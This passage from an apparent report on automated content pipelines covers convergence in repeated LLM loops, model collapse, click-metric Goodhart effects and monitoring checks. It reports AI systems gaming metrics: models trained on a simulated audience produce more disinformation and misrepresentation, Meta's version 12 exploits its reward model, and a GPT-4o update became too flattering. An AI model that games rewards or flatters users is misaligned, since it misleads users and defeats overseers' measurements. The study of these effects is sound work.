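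The chains still repeated themselves most of the time. The average chain of 500 rounds contained 104 to 163 different sentences, so at least two-thirds of its outputs were exact repeats. Geng and colleagues also estimated how each chain moved between sentences and found that it spent 62 to 74 percent of its time on about ten of them. These figures probably overstate how much the meaning varied, because the study counted two sentences as different even if they differed only by a comma.

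Translation gave similar results. GPT-4o-mini, with sampling, produced many variants when it repeatedly translated sentences into another language and back. Google Translate, which returns nearly the same output for the same input, produced far fewer. For a publisher, the language model's translations are livelier but less faithful, because each new variant is another chance for the meaning to shift.

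In Tacheny's experiment, the instruction strongly affected how far repeated rewriting moved a sentence from its original meaning. A small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, processed the same opening sentence about the power of music under two prompts, for 50 rounds each. Tacheny measured similarity of meaning on a scale with a maximum of 1, which he had calibrated against human judgements. When the prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent, consecutive versions had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. When the prompt was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea, consecutive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

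The first loop was contracting and the second exploratory. Tacheny defined oscillation but did not observe it. He tested only one model and one sentence, which is weak support for his broader claim that such loops are predictable and controllable. The number of clusters he found in the contracting loop also depended on how much variation he allowed, ranging from five at the strictest setting to one at the loosest.

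Output can improve as it settles down. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. (This is not the Wu who recorded the 22 incidents.) The prompt asked for clearer, more concise writing that preserved every claim and number. The researchers measured each revision by its edit distance, the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer text.

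With the temperature at zero, the average edit distance fell from 5.9 percent in the first revision to 0.03 percent in the tenth. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature 94 percent did so, though 44 percent of the abstracts still changed in the last round. The default results closely followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585*e*^(−0.923*t*) + 0.007

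where Δₜ is the edit distance in round *t*. The first term shrinks by about 60 percent each round. The second is a floor of about 0.7 percent, made up of small changes of wording and punctuation that continue indefinitely.

The researchers then asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the versions of ten abstracts. It rated the tenth revision best every time and gave full marks for preserving the technical meaning. This is only modest evidence of better quality, because no human readers took part and a second language model may favor the same style of prose as the first. The evidence that revision soon stops changing the text is much stronger. Wu and colleagues suggest ending such a loop once the edits stay below a small threshold for consecutive rounds, which would also save the cost of further model calls.

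Each abstract settled on its own final version because the model was instructed to keep that abstract's claims and numbers. The Gemini radio station had no such requirement, and its commentary on entirely different songs converged on the same form.

### When different starting points end in the same place

Convergence is worst for a publisher when unrelated subjects produce the same content. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) found this with pictures in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a text prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture, and the description became the next prompt.

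Hintze and colleagues ran this loop 700 times from varied prompts, at seven temperature settings, for 100 rounds each. The runs ended in only 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". If a pipeline illustrated its articles this way, a story about a council meeting could end up with a picture of a lighthouse.

Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports the same pattern with four image generators and four describers, with longer prompts and with more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images became consistent after about 100 rounds, but some jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. An operator who monitors only for a complete standstill might mistake such a jump for a recovery.

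Hintze thinks the main cause is the training data, since the models learned from the kinds of pictures people like to take. The design of the loop probably contributes too, because a short description leaves out most of a picture and the image generator fills the gaps with something typical. After several rounds, little of the original subject remains. This would explain why higher temperatures did not help, since randomness changes the details the model fills in but can't restore what an earlier description left out.

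Convergence is easier to measure cleanly in computer programs, because software can separate a program's structure from its details exactly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to modify a small program 300 times in a row. The program was written in a simple language for steering an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, good or bad, so any convergence came from the model and its instructions rather than from a preference for better programs. For each program they recorded a "skeleton", which keeps the structure but blanks out the actions, directions and tests.

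Combining 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs gave 150 chains. In 87 percent of them, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program visited about 143 skeletons from the same starting points, so the language itself allowed plenty of variety.

Most of the model's changes reused an earlier structure and swapped details, such as "left" for "right". The Gemini station similarly rotated eight show titles through one template. Checking only for exact duplicates would miss both.

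Many chains of programs ended by alternating between two versions, the oscillation that Tacheny defined. Gurkan and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues had found similar two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing, and that in work by Perez and colleagues, texts passed from model to model moved towards common levels of toxicity, positivity and difficulty. A news site with such a loop could drift towards one tone while its subjects remained varied.

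### Loop designs that keep varying

Some chains of programs did keep exploring. The instruction to include "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 different programs and 140 skeletons over 30 runs, about as many as the random method. An instruction to apply "a small mutation" produced 52 programs and an average of 1.7 skeletons.

An operator can't predict which kind a prompt is by reading it. Gurkan and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could lead to very different behavior, and they recommend running a prompt repeatedly before relying on it. Testing a content pipeline this way also takes little effort. An operator can generate a few hundred items in a row without publishing them, then check whether the structure is still changing at the end.

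The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all sharing one skeleton, in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The researchers tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. This comparison used only one run for each model and prompt, and the researchers did not establish why reasoning helps.

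Changing the prompt or the model between rounds helps somewhat. Geng and colleagues found that alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one fixed prompt. Some sentences still recurred when alternating between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. An operator who rotates three prompts should therefore expect the output to repeat a larger set of forms, but that set may still become fixed.

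Variety is also easy to get if accuracy doesn't matter. Tacheny's negation prompt never settled, but reversing an article's meaning every day would make a news site useless. For factual content, the best design is often to remove the loop. If each article's context contains only the instructions and that day's sources, yesterday's phrases can't return through it. The articles may still resemble one another because the same model writes them all, but the resemblance should not grow from day to day.

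Fresh sources alone are not enough to keep a pipeline from repeating itself if its past output stays in the context, because news can change the subject of a paragraph without changing its form. All four radio stations could search the web, and the Gemini station still filled months of broadcasts with one template.

How a pipeline stores its history affects how easily an operator can correct it. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) inserted text into loops that had settled and checked whether the change lasted. In a loop that kept only its recent history, the inserted text usually dropped out of the context before the run ended, and lasting change was less common than in a loop that kept everything. Kaplanski infers that limited memory makes a loop harder to divert and also harder to correct once it has drifted.

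A single message telling a radio station to stop using its catchphrase could fail for this reason. The message would drop out of the context while the station kept adding new material in the old style. The guide pipeline described earlier avoids this problem by loading its operator's corrections into the instructions on every run. If a station is already stuck, its operator may also need to clear the contaminated history.

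### The slower loop through training data

The loops above operate while the model stays fixed. A slower loop forms when developers train a new model on text that an earlier model wrote, such as a site's own archive. They may also do this by accident when they collect web pages that other pipelines produced.

The simplest example replaces the language model with a bell curve, or normal distribution, with variance σ², the usual measure of spread. The pipeline draws *n* samples from this curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. It then draws *n* samples from the new curve, discards the old ones and repeats the process.

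The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples' mean always lies at least as close to them, by this measure, as the true mean does, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/*n*)σ². Each round repeats the error, and after *t* rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗσ²

With *n* = 100, each round loses 1 percent of the variance on average, so about 37 percent remains after 100 rounds. A few runs that stay wide by chance raise this average, and the median run keeps about 13 percent.

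Samples far from the mean decline the most. Initially, about 4.6 percent of samples lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value, only about 0.1 percent lie that far from the mean, even if the mean has not moved. In a collection of news articles, unusual subjects and minority styles would disappear first, and a reader who sampled a few typical articles would not notice the loss.

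*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, made the equivalent problem in AI models widely known. In model collapse, as Geng and colleagues summarise it, repeated training on a model's own output can reduce coverage of the original data. As a remedy, Gerstgrasser and colleagues later proposed keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it.

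The bell curve shows why keeping old data matters. Say each round adds 100 generated samples to the collection, discards nothing, and fits the curve to everything. When the collection holds *k* batches, including the original, the latest round has multiplied the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100*k*²). These losses shrink so quickly that more than 99 percent of the variance survives however many rounds are run. After 100 rounds, the original samples make up less than 1 percent of the collection, but they and the other early batches still keep the curve from narrowing much.

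This calculation is favourable to the remedy because it assumes that the generator has no preferences of its own. Real models do, as the lighthouses suggest. The last two rows of the table assume that each batch of generated samples has 10 percent less variance than the curve it came from:

| What each round trains on | Expected variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New samples only | 90% | 37% |
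| All samples so far, including the originals | 99% | 99% |
| New samples only, with 10% narrowing | 32% | Less than 0.01% |
| All samples so far, with 10% narrowing | 81% | 65% |

Keeping the originals still prevents a rapid collapse, but the spread keeps shrinking slowly. An operator would also need to limit the proportion of generated text or select it for variety.

The dispute in 2026 is mainly about how closely real training resembles the first row. Geng and colleagues cite *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) for the argument that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic conditions. This argument is persuasive for large developers, who have little reason to discard their human-written data. It is less reassuring for a small publisher that repeatedly trains a model on its latest month of automated articles, which is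 the setup in the first row.

Retaining old data has a limit in news. An archive of human writing from 2020 preserves a variety of styles but contains nothing about this year's council. If machines write most of the new text about a subject, there may be few human originals to keep.

### Machine translations in small-language Wikipedias

Languages with few speakers already face this shortage. Wikipedia can be one of the largest sources of online text in these languages, and developers use it to train translation systems and other language models. In 2025 Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that people who did not speak these languages had filled some Wikipedia editions with machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition, deleted almost everything in it.

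This loop can form without any one person running all of it. A translation system makes an error in Greenlandic. A well-meaning volunteer who doesn't know the language can't see the error and posts the result as an article, which a developer then collects as an example of good Greenlandic. The next system learns the error and produces more text that contains it. Small editions are more vulnerable to this than an English edition because they have fewer readers to correct a garbled sentence and less human writing to outweigh it.

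Editors can identify the machine-translated pages, and developers' use of Wikipedia is well known, but it is much harder to show how many of a later system's errors come from those pages. Translation into a small language is poor anyway when there is little text to learn from. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to train the same system with and without the suspect pages and ask fluent speakers to compare the translations.

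## How optimising for traffic or sales pulls content away from quality

A pipeline that publishes more of whatever raised its clicks or sales can get worse even if it reads its sources correctly and never uses its own old articles as input. Random differences between clicks and quality only waste some effort, but if poor articles attract more clicks than good ones, the pipeline will produce more poor articles.

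### Selecting on a noisy metric

Suppose the hypothetical 400-article site scores each headline by its clicks. Write the score as *m* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is quality and *e* is noise, meaning everything else that affects clicks, such as the time of day or a striking photograph. Measure both as distances from the average, so that each has a mean of zero, and assume that they are independent and normally distributed. A headline with score *m* then has an expected quality of

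E[*q* | *m*] = *m* × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q² and σ_e² are the variances of quality and noise.

Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance of *q* and *m* is σ_q², and the variance of *m* is σ_q² + σ_e². Let *b* be the covariance divided by the variance. The remainder *q* − *bm* is then uncorrelated with *m*, and because the two are jointly normal, they are also independent. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, so the expected quality at score *m* is *bm*.

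If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and noise a standard deviation of 2, then *b* is 1/(1 + 4), or one-fifth. A headline that scores 5 above average is, on average, only 1 above average in quality. The table applies this to a site that generates several headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks:

| Headlines to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Average quality if the site could select on quality itself |
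|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Four-fifths of the winner's lead is luck, so the best of 100 headlines would score about 1.1 on average, instead of 5.6, if the site used it again with fresh noise. An operator could easily mistake this drop for audience fatigue. If the analysis picked contrarian openings because they scored highest, the guide pipeline's figure probably overstates their advantage for the same reason.

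Still, quality rises in every row of the table. Selecting on a noisy metric improves quality less than the dashboard suggests, but it beats choosing at random.

### When a higher score means worse content

For optimisation to do actual harm, there has to be content that raises the metric by lowering quality. A headline implying that the council hid a report may attract more clicks than an accurate one about the same meeting. In the model, this makes the correlation ρ between *q* and *e* negative. With the same standard deviations of 1 and 2, the fraction of the score that reflects quality becomes

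*b* = (1 + 2ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

| Correlation between quality and the rest of the score | Value of *b* | Expected quality of a headline that scores 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |

A mild conflict between clicks and quality only slows the improvement. Once the correlation falls below −0.5, the most-clicked headlines are worse than average, and choosing from a longer list makes the selected headline even worse.

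An operator could estimate the correlation between clicks and quality from the site's archive, but the estimate would cover only headlines that somebody was willing to write. A language model can generate headlines well beyond that range. Suppose *x* measures how dramatic a headline is, quality is 2*x* − *x*², and the click score is 6*x* − *x*². Raising *x* from 0 to 1 improves both, since a flat headline hides a good story. Quality peaks at *x* = 1, where it equals 1, but the click score keeps rising until *x* = 3, where it reaches 9 and quality has fallen to −3. A test on mildly dramatic headlines would show clicks and quality rising together, which would give the operator good reason to trust clicks, even though pursuing more clicks beyond *x* = 1 would lower quality.

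Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Pandey describes a ranking system whose stated goal was "relevant, useful content", but whose developers trained it on clicks and other quick interactions. Readers clicked on the items it ranked higher, and the next round of training increased those items' advantage. The click rate rose and the standard measure of prediction accuracy stayed level, while the mix of content became more sensational and repetitive, and retention and user trust declined.

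The team took several weeks to notice the drift, through a dip in retention, internal reviews and audits of the content mix. A further test showed that items with high click rates did not tend to have high long-term value. Other teams owned the signals that could have revealed the drift sooner, but sampled them infrequently. In Bajaj's terms the blindness was incidental, because detecting the drift required no new measurement.

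In another of Pandey's cases, a recommendation system learned a narrow pattern that reliably produced engagement and began showing people very similar items. Its click rate stayed flat, but people viewed less in each session and gave up scrolling more often. The team confirmed the problem after one to two weeks by measuring variety, which it had not been monitoring. Both systems ranked existing items. A pipeline that also writes its items has more ways to raise the click rate, because it isn't limited to what other people have made.

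### How early clicks lock in a style

Clicks can also settle an editorial choice between equally good options. Suppose the 400-article site has two headline styles, questions and statements, that readers like equally. The software shows each style in proportion to its past clicks, starting from a count of one each. Probability theorists call this a Pólya urn. In the original version, someone draws a ball from an urn holding one red and one blue ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats.

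The first click is equally likely to go to either style. If it goes to a question, the counts become 2 for questions and 1 for statements, so two-thirds of the next headlines are questions and the second click has a 2/3 chance of going to one. The chance that questions get both clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Statements are equally likely to get both, which leaves a 1/3 chance of an even split.

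The pattern holds for any number of clicks *n*. Each order in which questions receive *k* of the clicks has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the probability by the number of orders gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*, so every split, from all questions to all statements, is equally likely.

In a fifth of all runs, one style eventually takes more than 90 percent of the headlines. The split also changes more slowly over time, and after 1,000 clicks, another click moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The dashboard shows no problem, because readers click just as often whatever the split. An editor who sees that question headlines earn 85 percent of the site's clicks may well conclude that readers prefer them. Comparing clicks per view would correct this impression, because the rate would be the same for both styles.

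A fair trial of each style at the start prevents most of the problem. If the software begins with a count of 50 clicks for each style, the final share of questions lands between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. Always showing the style with the most clicks is much worse than showing styles in proportion to their clicks, because the first lucky click can then fix the choice permanently. The 400-article site comes close to always showing the leader when it fills each day's slots from the top of its topic ranking.

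### Learning only from what the pipeline publishes

The 400-article site has click counts only for articles it has published, so it corrects overestimates of a topic's popularity but can leave underestimates uncorrected. If a lucky week pushes celebrity news too high in the ranking, the site publishes more of it, and the new click data bring the estimate back down. But the site stops covering the council if an unlucky week pushes council news too low, and it then collects no data that could raise the estimate. The zeros recorded for council news when an analytics request failed would keep the site from covering the council long after an engineer had fixed the request.

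The guide pipeline was able to withdraw its early rule about the creator's own story because it had later posts in that style to compare with the others. If the first analysis had ranked the style last instead of first, the pipeline might have stopped producing such posts, leaving no later ones to test the ranking.

A site can get this information by giving some slots to topics chosen at random. If it reserves 5 percent of its 400 daily articles and has 40 topics, each topic gets about 15 random articles a month. This small share would be enough to show that people still read council news, provided the site starts early. Readers who came for council news will eventually leave, and a later test would measure only the preferences of those who stayed.

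Random slots solve only the problem of missing data. They show which topics would get clicks, but not whether the articles are accurate. An article about an invented council meeting will still score higher than one about a real meeting if it gets more clicks.

### Training on a simulated audience

Ranking changes what a pipeline selects, while training on audience reactions changes the model that writes the content. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training makes a model less truthful. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output).

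The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each text, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members with different personas, who each commented on both versions and picked one.

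El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. With text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments. Unlike a vote, a comment might show that a customer liked a pitch because of one claim about battery life.

After training, GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged harmful behaviour. The table gives the rates before training and after training with text feedback:

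| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

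Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The best-known result, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of social posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 28.9 percent. The average of the two models' rates rose from 4.72 to 5.16 percent, an increase of about 9 percent. Averaging the two relative changes instead gives an increase of about 80 percent, which puts too much weight on Qwen's low starting point.

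Several of the other changes are too small to be strong evidence on their own. If each model wrote one message per test item, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in its disinformation in social posts, from about 17 to 49, is unlikely to be chance. Nine of the ten rates moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than most of the individual changes, although the ten are not independent because they come from only two models.

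The results also give little evidence that success requires dishonesty. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's share of wins against its untrained version in the sales task rose by only 0.08 percentage points, yet its misrepresentation rate rose to 1.43 percent, the largest relative increase in that task. Llama's social posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between performance and harm in eight of ten cases, but each correlation uses only three models, the untrained one and its two trained versions.

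The researchers tested one of the gains on people. Participants read two descriptions of a product, one from the trained Llama and one from the original, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated audience had preferred it at almost the same rate, 55.9 percent. This is good evidence that a publisher could use a simulated audience to make its sales text more persuasive before any customer sees it.

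Most of that gain must have come from pitches without a detected falsehood, probably through better style or a better choice of what to emphasise. The trained model's share of wins rose by about six percentage points, while the share of its pitches containing a misrepresentation rose only from 2.28 to 2.6 percent. This result is awkward for an operator because the training does improve the text and adds only about three false pitches per thousand. At that rate, the 400-article site would publish roughly one more false article a day.

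### Meta's supervised loop

Meta has run a loop of this kind on real users, with far more supervision than most publishers could provide. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and September 2025, the last eight for public release. Its stated goal was to increase engagement breadth and depth, which are roughly how many people use the characters and how much each person uses them.

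Meta could not train directly on these figures, because engagement is a statistic about many users, with no formula showing how a different word would change it. The developers therefore trained a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer, mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. If it gives two replies scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is

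1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 point gives 73 percent. The developers then trained the chat model to write replies with higher scores, released it, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

The reward score is a proxy for engagement, which is itself a proxy for the user's benefit. Most of Meta's safeguards were meant to keep the reward score accurate. Before training the reward model, Meta filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to reward those features. It also limited any one character to 3 percent of the data so that the most popular ones would not dominate. Annotators flagged "templated" replies that repeated a pattern across conversations. Meta checked the reward model's results with a second reward model that compared replies side by side.

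Meta also used its users' behaviour cautiously. It trained models to predict five reactions, including whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but found the data too noisy to use as the main reward. That caution seems justified, because a user who replies "that's not what I asked" also counts as continuing the conversation.

Each public version went through a seven-day controlled test, in which randomly chosen groups of users got different models. Seven of the eight versions raised both kinds of engagement, by up to 8.8 percent for breadth and 19.4 percent for depth. The exception was version 12, which lowered engagement depth by 2.9 percent. The reward model rated its replies better in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7 percent on internal traffic, the conversations that Meta's own testers and contractors held with the model.

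The high score on user traffic was a sign of trouble. Version 12 had become very good at scoring well with the reward model on one kind of conversation, but real users liked it less than the score suggested. Meta afterwards set a ceiling of 65 percent for the reward-model win rate and now treats any higher result as a warning. Most alarms go off when a figure gets worse, so an operator relying on those alone would have judged version 12 a success. The 65 percent ceiling is specific to Meta's reward model, but a publisher could set its own from the gains that earlier, sound releases achieved.

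Emojis and stock phrases also spread through the replies, despite the filters. A reward model can easily pick up a slight preference for such features, and each round of training then produces more of them. Nie and colleagues argue that a monitored loop corrects itself. This is plausible because every round gathers new human judgements of the latest model's replies, and annotators who are tired of a phrase can mark it down. The 400-article site has no annotators, second judge or comparison group, so their conclusion doesn't extend to it.

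Even for Meta, the argument covers only part of the problem. A drop in engagement shows that the reward model has stopped predicting engagement, but not whether engagement still reflects what is good for users, because Meta also measures success by engagement. If a character kept lonely people talking by flattering them, that would count as an improvement in every test. This is a practical concern, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. A seven-day test is also too short to catch a decline like the one in Pandey's ranking system, which took several weeks to appear in retention.

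Meta also measured how well its characters followed instructions. The share of replies that did so rose from 59.2 to 84.8 percent, and violations fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent, so optimising for engagement did not make the model worse at everything else. These figures measure whether the characters did what their creators specified, but not whether users benefited from talking to them.

### When the operator wants only traffic

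Meta and the operator of Pandey's ranking system both said they wanted something beyond clicks, but some publishers may not want anything more. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation by Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) for the technology site Futurism, describes how Brown Brothers Media bought established publications and filled them with AI-generated articles. By their count, the company published many thousands of articles a month. In 2025 it said its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify.

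The investigation accuses the company of plagiarism and of using fake writers. Harrison Dupré (2026) adds in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the sites published fabricated reporting and first-hand accounts on a large scale, and that the company bought more sites as its process became more automated. The acquisitions included *Space Daily*, which covered space exploration, and the vegan magazine *VegOut*. According to AV Club's *Read This*, VegOut's founder, who had run it for about ten years, complained publicly that the buyers had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

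Judged only by traffic, this was a success. Clicks are a proxy metric for a publisher who wants good articles, but for one who wants clicks they are the goal, so the metric and the goal have not diverged. No monitoring system would help the second publisher, who has nothing they want to detect. By that reasoning, worthless content is not a failure of the pipeline, just as pollution is not a failure of a profitable factory.

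The definition of gray failure leads to a different answer because it depends on what a news site's readers find. A person who reads an invented first-hand account has received a bad article, whatever the owner intended. This standard is more useful for the public because a publisher can't meet it by simply aiming lower. Better monitoring may be enough when the operator wants quality, but when the operator wants only traffic, pressure to improve has to come from readers, advertisers, courts or the companies that supply the traffic.

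Brown Brothers Media's *Company News* announced that every publication in the network operated under "a shared commitment to source attribution, factual accuracy, and transparent authorship". The company's *Our Publications* described 13 independently edited sites with more than 25 editors and writers. If the network published 5,000 articles a month, 25 people would each have been responsible for about 200, or nine or ten every working day. They would have had less than an hour for each article, which is too little to report a story and check it. If Futurism's findings are right, the sites failed to meet the company's own standard as well as their readers'.

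The company admitted "to varying degrees" that it used AI to assist its writing, AV Club reports, but Futurism concluded that AI had generated much of the material entirely. The company began deleting large amounts of content after the reporters asked questions. By 30 September 2026, 13 days after the investigation appeared, it had paused publishing, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026).

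It is less clear how much of the process ran without people. The sites often published many slight variations on one story under long, emotionally manipulative headlines, as a pipeline would if it copied whatever had worked before. But a person watching the traffic figures could have chosen to do the same. The case is strong evidence that mass-produced articles could win a large audience, but weaker evidence about how a fully automatic loop behaves.

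### What search engines do about mass-produced pages

Most of Brown Brothers Media's traffic seemed to come from Google. Its sites often appeared at the top of the "For You" page in Google News, where their repeated versions of a story crowded out other publishers. Google's ranking software was therefore part of the feedback loop, because the clicks it brought made the next article worth producing.

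Google's spam policies have prohibited this since March 2024 as "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping readers. The rule applies whether software or people write the pages, so a site may use AI as long as its pages have some value. Sites that break the rule can rank lower or disappear from the results. A companion rule covers buying lapsed web addresses to exploit their old reputation, but it does not obviously apply to Brown Brothers Media, which bought publications that were still running.

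The rule is harder to enforce than to write, because Google has to infer a publisher's purpose and the value of its pages from measurable signals, which are also proxies. The company claimed its 50 million monthly page views more than a year after the rule took effect. When Futurism's reporters contacted Google before publication, Google gave them a generic comment and did not seem to take any lasting action.

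That appeared to change after the investigation came out. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek account of Futurism's reporting, says that about two weeks later the sites had vanished from Google News and were extremely hard to find in ordinary search. Even searching for a site's exact name returned only its social media accounts, mentions on other sites or unrelated organisations. The sites had stopped publishing, which could explain their absence from a news feed that favours recent articles, but would not normally hide them from people searching by name. Google therefore probably removed or demoted the sites, and the timing suggests that it did so because of the publicity.

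A penalty on a whole site also affects its good pages. *Space Daily* and *VegOut* had published human-written articles for years before the sale, and readers may now have trouble finding them through Google.

A search penalty is a poor warning for an operator who cares about quality but watches only traffic. Visits can keep rising until the search engine acts, and by then the site may have published thousands of bad articles. The operator sees a sudden loss of readers but not which articles caused it, so someone has to review the content to find them.

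## Automated checks on data, operation and output variety

Operators can install automated checks at every stage of the pipeline to catch failures before a search penalty reveals them. The simplest checks confirm that jobs run and data arrive. Others compare the data with a written description, or this week's output with output from an earlier period. None of these checks can verify that an article is true, but they need few enough resources to run on everything, and many of the failures described so far would have triggered at least one.

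### Heartbeats

A heartbeat monitor raises an alarm when an expected signal does not arrive. Healthchecks, for example, is a tool for monitoring scheduled jobs. Each job sends it a web request when it finishes, and the tool notifies the operator if the request is late. This catches failures that leave no program running to report them, such as a power cut or a scheduler that never started.

The software company GitLab monitors its jobs for completion in this way and has a separate check for jobs that never start. Wu's system needed such a check, because one daily job had been built but never ran after everyone forgot to schedule it. A heartbeat monitor could have caught this only if somebody had added the job to its list of expected signals. That list should therefore not be copied from the schedule, or it will have the same gap.

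An operator also has to decide how long to wait before raising an alarm. *Alerting*, the guidance for the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus, recommends allowing time for at least two full runs, so that a single failure doesn't trigger an alarm. For a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour, it suggests 10 hours. The wait can be much shorter for the hypothetical 400-article site, where the average gap between articles is 3.6 minutes. If articles appear at random times, an alarm set to go off after 30 minutes without one would do so by chance about once every ten days, and an alarm set to 45 minutes about once every two years.

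The signal that a pipeline is working should come from its published output. In the Azure failure described earlier, heartbeats kept arriving by an internal route while customers had no connection. A program on a different network would avoid this problem by loading the home page and checking the time of the newest article, though it would not detect an article full of nonsense.

Monitors can fail silently too, as when a stray character disabled Wu's monitoring script for seven days. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes how to detect such failures. The operator creates an alert that is always active and sends it every few minutes to an outside service, which warns the operator when the alert stops arriving.

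### Freshness and completeness

Freshness targets limit how old data may be. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter in a workbook on running reliable services, lists three common forms: a set percentage of the data is processed within a set time, the oldest data is no older than a set age, or the job finishes successfully within a set time. A game company might promise that 99 percent of the actions affecting a player's score will show on the scoreboard within 30 minutes.

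These forms catch different faults. A job that copies the same old table every night still meets its target for finishing on time, and it gives the file a new date. Only a limit on the age of the data, read from the records in the table, would have exposed the app-store table that was six months out of date.

When data are late, Google advises delaying the steps that depend on them, because it considers stale data almost always better than incorrect data. This is good advice for the site's topic ranking, where yesterday's figures do little harm, but it is riskier for a concert listing, which becomes incorrect as it ages.

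A completeness target covers data that never arrive. The same chapter includes a case study by Igor Maravić of the music service Spotify, which records hundreds of billions of user actions a day and pays royalties based on them. Spotify defines completeness as the percentage of successfully published records that its system delivers, and a separate auditing system compares the published and delivered counts every day. Spotify also limits the share of records assigned to the wrong hour, because they make the count for one period too low and the count for a later one too high. If the 400-article site counted late-evening clicks towards the next day, its nightly ranking would underrate articles published that evening.

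The site can keep a similar count of its articles. If it selects 400 topics, the numbers of articles published, rejected and failed should add up to 400. A shortfall means some step lost an article without reporting it.

Spotify sets no target for the quality or accuracy of what its system delivers. Maravić compares the system to a postal service, which should deliver mail on time, intact and unopened. Under that standard, a site could publish 400 invented stories and still have 100 percent completeness.

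Measuring each step separately can miss faults between steps. In Google's example, one step adds a field for a later step to use, but the later step drops the field because it wasn't built to handle it, and both steps report success. On a news site, the retrieval step might label a source as satire, and the writing step might ignore the label and present the satire as fact.

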